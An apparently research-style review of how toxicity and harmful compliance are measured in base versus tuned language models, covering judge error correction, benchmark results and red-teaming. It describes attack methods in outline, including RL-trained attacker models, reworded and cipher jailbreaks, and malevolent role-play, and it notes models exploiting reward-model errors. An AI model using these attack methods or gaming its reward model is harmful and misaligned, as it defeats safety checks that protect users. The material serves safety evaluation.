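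The 0.83 is a weak estimate of how often the model does harm because it comes from the prompt set with the dating-app questions. A temperature of 2.0 also tends to produce incoherent text, which a judge may misread. Huang and colleagues filtered out answers containing only control symbols because their judge had marked them as successful attacks.

### How judge errors shrink the gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. If $a$ is the true one-shot rate, a fraction $a$ of outputs are toxic and the judge flags TPR of them. The remaining $1-a$ are clean and it flags FPR of those. The expected attack success rate is the sum:

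$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Suppose the true toxicity rates are 30% for a base model and 2% for its tuned version. The judge catches 80% of toxic outputs from either model, but wrongly flags 5% of the base model's clean outputs and 10% of the tuned model's. Out of 1,000 base outputs, it flags 240 of the 300 toxic ones and 35 of the 700 clean ones, which gives a measured rate of 27.5%. Out of 1,000 tuned outputs, it flags 16 of the 20 toxic ones and 98 of the 980 clean ones, which gives 11.4%. The measured reduction is 2.4-fold instead of fifteenfold, and 86% of the tuned model's flagged outputs are clean.

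Unequal error rates explain only part of this. If the false positive rate (FPR) were 5% for both models, the tuned model would score 6.5%, and the reduction would still look only 4.2-fold. When almost all of a model's outputs are clean, even a small FPR produces more flags than the toxic outputs do. A model with no toxic outputs would have a measured rate equal to the FPR.

There are reasons to expect a higher FPR for tuned models. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a human check of 500 verdicts by a language-model judge. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, an FPR of about 14%. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related text, such as a warning or a legitimate alternative. Base models seldom write such responses. Errors can also make the tuned model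 look less toxic, if the judge misses implied abuse. In the example above, though, halving the TPR for the tuned model would remove only 8 of its 114 flags.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced toxicity by filtering training data and outputs, without preference tuning, and asked people to rate the results. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives, according to the raters. In the most heavily filtered model, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

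Two systems with the same true toxicity rate can get different measured rates even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

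False positives accumulate with repeated sampling. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, a model that never produced anything toxic would have an at-least-once rate of 64% over 50 answers, the same as model A. A judge's errors probably cluster on certain prompts, which would make the inflation smaller. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the effect in an audit with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, an attack based on mass sampling had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for false positives. Judges' accuracy in the audit also varied with the target model and the attack, and was often close to chance. The audit probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only outputs that one automatic judge had already flagged.

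### Correcting for the judge

If the two error rates are known, the equation can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$\hat a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the base model this gives $(0.275-0.05)/0.75 = 0.30$, and for the tuned model $(0.114-0.10)/0.70 = 0.02$. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

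The correction works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR, meaning the judge does better than chance. It also needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, with enough toxic and clean examples to estimate both error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed. This removes false positives but can't account for toxic outputs that the judge missed.

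Calibration adds uncertainty of its own. With $n$ test outputs, and $m_1$ toxic and $m_0$ clean outputs in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n} + (1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

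For the tuned model, the middle term dominates once the test set is large. If people had labelled 200 clean outputs, the 95% interval around the corrected 2% would run from zero to nearly 8%. Narrowing it to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 6,800 labelled clean outputs. When the true rate is this low and the judge this poor, people could get the same precision with less work by labelling about 750 of the tuned model's answers directly and ignoring the judge.

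Calibrating the judge on one model and using the result for both saves labels. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is truly good or bad, not on which model wrote it. That assumption is false in the worked example, where using the base model's error rates to correct the tuned model's score gives 8.5% instead of 2%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a judge to grade two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put it 33 points behind. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed this confident error, but the resulting interval was too wide to tell which model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting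 the judge's error rates for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when those rates differ a lot. Base and tuned models write so differently that separate calibration should be the default when comparing them.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version should first write down what counts as a toxic output and check that the prompts can elicit one. They should report both the one-shot rate and the at-least-once rate, along with the number of attempts, $K$. Publishing the verdict on every answer is better still, because readers can calculate either rate for any smaller number of attempts.

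The attack conditions are harder to match, because the two models need different kinds of prompts. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful requests as unfinished passages when testing base models, and uses ordinary requests after instruction tuning. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that identical procedures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, a toxicity test for Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of toxicity. Researchers still have to show that the passage and the request are about equally provocative. Testing both models in both formats would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

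Seemingly minor settings can matter as much as the attack. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same token-search attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several reasonable set-ups. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time depending on the chat template, the token filter and the numerical precision, but only 47% of the time without a system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Temperature should be the same for both models, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends testing every setting that users can choose. Answer length also matters, because a longer answer has more room for abuse, and a strict limit can cut a word in half and leave a fragment that looks like an insult, as Welbl and colleagues noticed with 20-token continuations.

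When an attack adapts to its target, evaluators should run a new search for prompts against each model, with the same budget. Testing the base model with prompts found by attacking the tuned model measures how well the attack transfers, which is a different quantity.

Many safety test sets are too small to measure a low rate well. According to Beyer and colleagues, they typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, and 75 successes out of 150 give a 95% interval from 42% to 58%. By the same method, 3 successes out of 150 give an interval from 0.4% to 5.7%, so a tuned model's measured rate of 2% could be off by a factor of three or more. Giving the tuned and untuned models the same prompts helps, because researchers can then compare the models prompt by prompt, which removes the variation due to some prompts being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this, along with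 standard errors that allow for related questions, since ten rewordings of one request are not ten independent tests.

Training is also partly random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that models fine-tuned with different random seeds differed in their safety results. Comparing one base model with one tuned model therefore only describes that pair, and a claim about the tuning method needs several training runs.

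## Results on fixed prompts

In 2023 Meta tested its Llama 2 models on ToxiGen, a benchmark whose prompts list toxic sentences about a minority group for the model to continue. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the percentage of generations that were toxic, which was 0% for the tuned chat models, as *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) notes. Scores of zero can't be used to compare the chat models or detect a later improvement. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on RealToxicityPrompts is also weak evidence about tuning, because both models were already tuned.

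Assistants now differ little in their ToxiGen scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives ToxiGen scores for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Every Olmo 3 checkpoint in its safety tables scored at least 99.9 out of 100, including those that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, so the benchmark can't measure what preference tuning adds.

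### Four base models and their tuned versions

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared four small base models from Meta and Google with the versions those companies had tuned as assistants. The 2,400 prompts consisted of 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same collection that had scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity, and 400 from a separate benchmark, with 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, of up to 50 tokens, at temperature 0. A continuation counted as toxic if the Dynabench hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5.

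The last column of the table shows results from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the tuned models further on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | Base | Tuned by its developer | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
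| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Developers' tuning lowered the rate of toxic outputs in all four pairs, by about a third for Llama 2 and nine tenths for Gemma 2. Hawkins and colleagues also used a Bayesian model to compare the classifier's continuous scores and found a credible difference for every pair. Comparing these pairs doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

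The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. The base models produced toxic text 1.3% to 2.2% of the time on the random sample, compared with 8.7% to 15.2% on the severe prompts. A judge that looked for more than hate speech would probably have given higher rates for both versions. Because the experiment used one answer per prompt, it doesn't measure how often a prompt would produce at least one toxic answer over several tries.

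Nearly all of Llama 2's improvement came from prompts that were already extremely toxic. The percentages convert to about 220 toxic outputs for the base model and 150 for the chat model. The count fell from 152 to 78 on the severe prompts, rose from 22 to 28 on the random sample, and fell from 46 to 44 on the four topics combined. The two Gemma models improved on all three groups of prompts.

### The rise on gender prompts

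On the 100 gender prompts, the Llama 2 base model produced 7 toxic outputs and the chat model produced 15. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of outputs as independent, gives p = 0.11 for this difference. Because both models answered the same prompts, a better test would count only the prompts on which the verdict changed, but the published rates don't identify them. That test would give p = 0.008 if the chat model's outputs were also toxic on all seven prompts where the base model's were, and p = 0.13 if they were toxic on none of the seven. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the chat model's outputs were toxic on at least five of those seven prompts.

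The gender result also stands out partly because it is the largest rise among 16 comparisons, four topics for each of four model pairs. The tuned model did better in 13 of them. The other two rises were from 11 to 12 on race for Llama 2 and from 4 to 9 on religion for Llama 3.1. With 100 prompts per topic, some rises are likely even if tuning has no harmful effect.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier flagged refusals that repeated a demeaning sentence about women, but Hawkins and colleagues did not test for this.

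Their results for a community version of the chat model, trained to be "uncensored", are mixed. This version had 8 toxic outputs on the gender prompts, compared with the chat model's 15, as the conjecture would predict if the uncensored version refused less. But it had 15 on the religion prompts, compared with the chat model's 8, which the conjecture doesn't explain. Reading the chat model's 15 flagged outputs on the gender prompts would settle the question.

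### Further training on harmless data

For the second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained for one pass over Dolly's 15,000 examples on a single modest graphics processor. Dolly covers tasks such as question answering and summarization, and its makers did not intend it to contain toxic material.

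Five of the six models became more toxic, by at least 2.5 percentage points. Gemma-2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above its base model's 5.0%. Llama 2 was the exception, but it started with the highest rate of any tuned model, and tuning had reduced its rate the least.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. If the models forgot their safety training, each should drift back toward its own base model's rate. If they learned patterns from the new data, models trained on the same data should converge on a similar rate. The results fit the second explanation slightly better. The six tuned models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the extra training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it, and their final rates did not follow the order of the base models' rates. Llama 2 had the most toxic base model and the least toxic final version, while Gemma-2B had the reverse. Four model pairs are too few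 to decide between the explanations. Judging by their names, the retrained models were also compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which could have changed the rates too.

The third experiment tested popular versions of the developers' tuned models that other people had trained further and uploaded to Hugging Face. The uncensored version of Llama 2 had a rate of 10.0%, slightly above the base model's. But a version of Gemma 2 altered to remove its refusals had a rate of only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% before the change, or about 18 toxic outputs instead of 15. Gemma 2's low rate on these prompts was therefore mostly due to something other than refusals.

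Language-specific training had small and inconsistent effects. On the severe prompts, the rate was 5.7% for a German version of Llama 3.1 and 10.2% for a Chinese version, against 7.2% for Meta's own version. The rate for one version of Phi-3 rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. Its name suggests that its makers used ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference tuning in one step. If so, preference tuning accompanied a large rise in this case, although the training data are unknown.

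### The same models on longer prompts

Toxicity fell by only a third from the Llama 2 7B base model to the chat model in Hawkins and colleagues' test, but it fell about seventyfold in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. The prompts in that study are the first halves of web documents in 17 languages and average about 400 tokens. Each model wrote ten completions per prompt, of up to 512 tokens at temperature 0.7, and Perspective scored them. The base model wrote at least one toxic completion for 48.1% of the English, French, German and Spanish prompts, and the chat model did so for 0.7%.

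Several differences between the studies could account for this. Perspective can register a drop in general rudeness that a hate-speech classifier would miss. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* also used the developers' chat templates, while Hawkins and colleagues don't mention using any. Without a template, a chat model may treat a sentence as text to continue and behave more like its base model. A limit of 512 tokens gives the model room for a full reply. Running both judges on both sets of outputs would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

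Among the 62 models, base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and both instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models scored clearly lower. The difference from base models, measured as Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.40 for instruction-tuned models and 0.43 for preference-tuned models. The two tuned groups differed by only 0.02. The groups contain different models trained on different data, so the averages are weak evidence of what each stage does.

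The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 2 models on Llama 2 and released versions from both before and after DPO, which allows a closer comparison. The figures below cover the same four languages.

| Model | Training | Average toxicity score | At least once in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 0.271 | 48.1% |
| Tülu 2 7B | SFT | 0.087 | 12.0% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | SFT, then DPO | 0.096 | 9.5% |
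| Llama 2 7B Chat | Meta's full tuning | 0.093 | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 0.298 | 50.7% |
| Tülu 2 13B | SFT | 0.135 | 24.4% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | SFT, then DPO | 0.108 | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Meta's full tuning | 0.076 | 0.5% |

SFT accounts for most of the drop in toxicity at both sizes. DPO then reduced the at-least-once rate by about a fifth for the 7B model and two fifths for the 13B model. But the 7B model's average score rose slightly over the same step, so whether DPO appears to have helped it depends on the measure. Meta's 7B chat model has almost the same average score as the Tülu models but far fewer toxic completions, presumably because its scores rarely reach the 0.5 cut-off.

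Some preference-tuned models showed no sign of improvement. The Archangel series consists of original Llama models tuned with several preference-tuning methods, with or without SFT first. These models produced toxic text at least once in ten tries for 48.5% to 52.0% of English prompts, about as often as the untuned Llama 2 models did across four languages. The choice of method made little difference, and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* suggests that the preference data may matter more.

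Improvements also carried over to other languages, though unevenly. For Italian prompts, the at-least-once rate fell from 44.9% for the Llama 2 7B base model to 1.2% for its chat version. For Japanese prompts, instruction tuning of Swallow 7B, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 2, cut the average score by about half, from 0.311 to 0.159. But the at-least-once rate fell only from 52.0% to 45.4%, so a user who kept regenerating responses would have been almost as likely to see a toxic one.

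### Openings from real red-teaming conversations

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, tested the Llama 2 7B pair on the opening messages of 100 conversations from Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming dataset. People had written these messages to attack a model, but they are fixed prompts here because nobody followed up on the tested models' replies.

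The average Perspective score was 0.133 for the base model and 0.075 for the chat model. A classifier that Chern and colleagues had trained on adversarial conversations gave averages of 0.552 and 0.273. By both measures, the chat model's average was roughly half the base model's. The classifier is probably more reliable here, because its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on a labelled set of adversarial conversations was 0.746, compared with 0.475 for Perspective.

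The researchers instructed the chat model to be harmless but gave the base model no such instruction. An uncensored chat model scored 0.143 on Perspective when prompted to be harmful and 0.080 when prompted to be harmless, a larger difference than the one between the base and chat models. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the chat model's improvement over the base model came from tuning.

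### Open models with a checkpoint from every stage

The results above cover models released in 2023 and 2024. For newer models, the best evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers published the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, 2026) tested the 7B checkpoints on harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench (436 requests) and AILuminate (1,200). They generated one answer per request, always picking the most likely token, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the answer gave real help. The rates therefore measure harmful compliance rather than abusive language.

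Olmo 3 has an Instruct branch that answers directly and a Think branch that writes out its reasoning first. The rates below are for final answers.

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (shared) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

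The large drop came entirely from SFT. DPO then raised the rate in both branches and on both benchmarks. For the Instruct model, the rise on SORRY-Bench was ten more harmful answers in 436, which could be chance, but on AILuminate it was about 50 more in 1,200, far too many to plausibly be chance. The rate also rose after DPO, from 14.2% to 24.9%, when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts more answers as compliance. Reinforcement learning reduced the rate again in three of the four columns, but only the Think model on SORRY-Bench ended below its SFT rate.

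The size of the first drop is less certain than its direction. Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to complete but used a chat template for the later checkpoints, so the change of format may account for some of the drop. The later comparisons don't have this problem because they are between checkpoints that all used the template.

Reinforcement learning directly from the base model raised the rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 55.7% when the training used general conversation, so training a base model to answer questions does not by itself make it safer. Training the base model to follow instructions with checkable constraints reduced the rate to 10.3%.

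SFT followed by preference tuning can have very different effects on toxicity when the SFT data are harmful. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), training on toxic examples raised a model's toxicity from 0.22 to 0.38, whereas DPO brought it down to between 0.11 and 0.15. Olmo 3's SFT data included examples of safe behaviour, which left much less for DPO to improve.

The developers' own results for the 7B Instruct model are more varied. All scores in this table are averages of three runs, and higher scores are better.

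| Test | What earns a good score | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Answer judged safe | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| WildGuard-Test | Answer judged safe | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| DoAnythingNow | Refusal | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests | Refusal | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| StrongREJECT | Little or no useful help | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests | Answering the request | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

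The scoring rules explain part of the disagreement. HarmBench and WildGuard-Test accept any safe answer, and the model improved on both. DoAnythingNow and WildJailbreak require a refusal, so a harmless reply that ignores the harmful part of the request counts as a failure. After DPO the model refused less often, even when the request was harmless, and some of its lost points probably come from harmless replies. But the StrongREJECT grader scores content, and the model's result there also worsened, so part of the decline appears to be real.

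The developers had used the first four tests in the table during development and kept StrongREJECT for the end. A developer who chooses between training recipes partly by their HarmBench scores will tend to get a good HarmBench score, even if the model is less safe on other prompts. The decline on StrongREJECT therefore deserves somewhat more weight than its size suggests.

Preference tuning doesn't always reduce refusals after SFT. The 7B Think model was much weaker after SFT, and its score on harmful WildJailbreak requests rose from 23.4 at that stage to 27.5 after DPO and 39.0 in the final model. Its HarmBench score also rose with DPO, from 67.8 to 72.7, but Latif and colleagues found that DPO increased harmful compliance on both of their benchmarks. The two teams used different prompts and judges, so neither result establishes the general effect of DPO on this model.

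Later training can also change refusals abruptly, so testing one version of a model may not predict how often the next will refuse. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the 32B Think model, the score on harmful WildJailbreak requests rose from 25.6 to 71.7, while the share of harmless requests that it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

### What a fixed list misses

Translating the prompts can change which of two models appears safer. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 HarmBench requests into templates, translated them and filled the gaps with new harmful details. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones, averaged over 60 languages. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation.

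Rewording the requests has a larger effect. Latif and colleagues applied 20 predetermined styles to the SORRY-Bench requests, including persuasive framings, slang, translations and ciphers. With the original wording, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of requests according to the benchmark's own judge, fewer than GPT-5.5 (17.0%) or Claude Opus 4.8 (23.2%). Under the most effective style for each model, compliance rose to 91.5% for the small model, 26.1% for GPT-5.5 and 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The small model's good score on the original list reflected how well it recognized requests in their usual form.

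A low score on a reworded list of prompts can also mislead. Most models complied with very few requests in cipher, but many probably couldn't decode the request or answer in the same cipher. A more capable model might understand the request and then either comply or refuse, so a low rate for today's model is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

Another gap is that most of the tests above used a single sampling temperature, which anyone who runs an open model can change. When Latif and colleagues raised the temperature of the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model after SFT, its rate on AILuminate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% up to a temperature of 1.0 and reached 14.1% at 1.3.

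Even these broader tests use prompts chosen in advance, whereas an attacker can keep trying until one approach works. Suppose a model always refuses in 19 of 20 prompt styles and always complies in the other. A test that averages over the styles gives a rate of 5%, but an attacker who tries them one at a time will succeed on every request. A tuned model's low rate on a fixed list is good evidence about how it handles those prompts and similar ones, but it is not an upper bound on the rate an attacker could reach by searching.

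## Attacks that adapt to the model

Human attackers can change their approach after every reply. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had people try to get harmful replies from base models and preference-tuned models, without telling them which kind they were talking to.

### Human attackers and four types of model

The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks, each a single conversation. For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, then tried to make an AI assistant say something offensive or harmful, usually over one to four turns. The researchers asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic.

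At every turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, which gave the worker twice as many chances to get a harmful answer. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation would produce at least one harmful answer 34% of the time, compared with 19% if the model gave one answer per turn.

Twelve models served as the assistant, four types in each of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The last three columns of the table show the number of attacks on each model.

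| Type | How it worked | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model given one sample conversation | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Base model given 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model, showing the two least harmful of 16 answers | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | Prompted model after reinforcement learning | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

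The researchers assigned workers to models at random, so they did not steer skilled attackers toward any one type. The 52B prompted model received almost half of all attacks because the researchers needed those conversations to train their reward model.

They measured success in two ways. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The reward model also gave every answer a harmlessness score, and the researchers kept the worst score in each conversation. Using the average instead made little difference to the results.

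### Which models were harder to attack

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the harmlessness score. The plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models showed no such trend. At 52B parameters, the RLHF model scored about the same as the rejection-sampling model. Both improved on average but still had many conversations with very poor scores.

The 14-example prompt, though full of courteous replies, gave the models little protection. Workers were about as successful against the prompted models as against the plain ones, and the plain 52B model scored slightly better on harmlessness than the prompted one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same prompt had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests. They suggest that the fixed prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation. Because the prompt made so little difference,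 the choice of baseline is less of a concern in this experiment.

Workers had the least success against the rejection-sampling models, but the researchers thought these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. A model that deflected every message would be almost impossible to provoke into toxic output, but it would also be useless. The reward model was trained on comparisons of helpfulness as well as harmlessness to discourage empty answers, but evidently this was not enough.

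The harmlessness score covers any kind of harm, and the attacks ranged from hate speech and bullying to violence, lying and requests for personal information. Some kinds of attack, such as asking for advice on violence, seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. None of these results is a toxicity rate, and a better average score across these attacks can't be converted into a percentage fall in abusive outputs.

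### How much the size trend depends on the reward model

The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. This conflict with the reward model's scores is serious because the workers' ratings are the only measure that the RLHF models had not been trained to improve. Workers may have adjusted their standards, for example by counting a subtle lapse as a successful attack when an assistant was otherwise fluent and careful. Or the larger models may have improved only according to the reward model. Either way, the conflict mainly weakens the claim that preference tuning works better on larger models, and does not settle whether tuning helped at any given size.

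People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers read 500 conversations with the 52B prompted model and 500 with the 52B RLHF model. On the five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker had a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

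Random disagreement of this kind is less of a problem than the low figures suggest. Each model faced more than a thousand attacks, so many errors would cancel out. Errors in both directions also pull the models' averages closer together, which could have hidden a real trend in the self-ratings. These errors can't explain the trend in the harmlessness score, which was calculated without the success ratings.

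A more serious weakness is that the reward model used to score the conversations had also supplied the training reward. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the RLHF models to do well on this score by design. A larger model may be better at finding answers that the reward model overrates, which would produce the same trend without any reduction in harm. They also trained each RLHF model with a reward model of its own size. If they then scored every conversation with the largest reward model, only the 52B RLHF model would have been graded by the same reward model used to train it, and this alone could explain some of the trend.

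The rejection-sampling result is evidence that the score reflects real differences in harmlessness. Those models differed from the prompted ones only in showing the answers that the reward model scored highest, and the workers, who never saw the scores, found them the hardest to attack. Across all conversations, attacks that the workers rated as more successful also tended to have worse harmlessness scores, although with a lot of scatter. This supports the RLHF result only in part, because reinforcement learning can push a model much further toward the reward model's mistakes than choosing from sixteen answers can. Some of the RLHF models' improvement is probably real, but its measured size is unreliable. Comparing the reviewers' ratings for the two 52B models would be a better test, because neither model was trained on those ratings.

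About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking than others. The main results held when the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the plan and the platform that supplied the worker, but this adjustment can't correct for attacks that nobody tried. Some workers reused one template with different words filled in, which let them finish more conversations but made the test more like a fixed list.

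In informal tests, the researchers found a type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. When they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, it produced offensive text because it readily followed instructions. The crowdworkers' results therefore probably understate how vulnerable the model was to a skilled attacker.

### Training a language model to attack

Human red teaming is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to attack another by writing the kinds of question that drew offensive replies.

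Their target was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, prompted to act as a chatbot. The prompt described an assistant that dislikes offensive language and can decline some questions, but the model had no preference tuning. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, stresses that the chatbot is "still just a language model".

To judge replies, Perez and colleagues trained a smaller version of Gopher on labelled conversations between people and chatbots. This classifier took both the conversation and the reply as input. Perspective, which scores only the reply, had done poorly in their tests.

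The researchers began with an untrained attacker that listed questions to ask someone. Half a million of these questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. After reinforcement learning, the most effective attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept exploiting one weakness. When the researchers used a stronger penalty for straying from ordinary text, the questions became about as varied as a set written by paid human attackers, and about as likely to draw offensive replies.

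Questions could draw toxic replies without being offensive themselves. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the untrained one. Many of the failures would therefore still have occurred if offensive user messages had been filtered out.

In this experiment the rate rose more than tenfold while the target and the judge stayed the same. That increase is as large as the biggest reductions Hawkins and colleagues found when they compared base and tuned models on fixed prompts. A tuned model tested with a trained attacker could easily look worse than a base model tested with a fixed list of prompts. Perez and colleagues did not test a tuned model, so their results can't show how much tuning would have helped.

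### The 196 prompts that worked on Llama 2

An attacker that repeats one successful question reveals little about a model's other weaknesses. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, addressed this by also rewarding the attacker for novelty. Their training objective was

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(x\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)\big] - \lambda_E \log \pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

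Here $\pi$ is the attacker, $z$ is a set of sample instructions it reads, $x$ is the prompt it writes and $y$ is the target's reply. The first two terms have the same form as the RLHF objective, with the attacker's starting model as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. However, $R(y)$ is a toxicity classifier's score, so training rewards offensive replies. The third term rewards randomness. Each $B_i(x)$ is higher when the prompt differs from earlier ones in wording or meaning, and the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. For attacks on assistants, the researchers also penalised gibberish.

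Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, to attack Llama 2 7B Chat, which had scored 0% for toxicity on ToxiGen's fixed prompts. They found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, as judged by the same type of classifier Meta had used in its evaluation. The experimental set-up they reused generates about 40,000 prompts. If this run did too, about 0.5% of the prompts succeeded.

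Most of the replies published as examples are not abusive. When asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, the model politely explained that cats are incapable of friendship, and the classifier rated the reply 99% likely to be toxic. It rated a reply claiming that dogs and cats can't live in the same house 91% likely to be toxic. A few replies could be read as demeaning, such as one denying that a Chinese cook has a personal life, but even these seem more confused than hostile.

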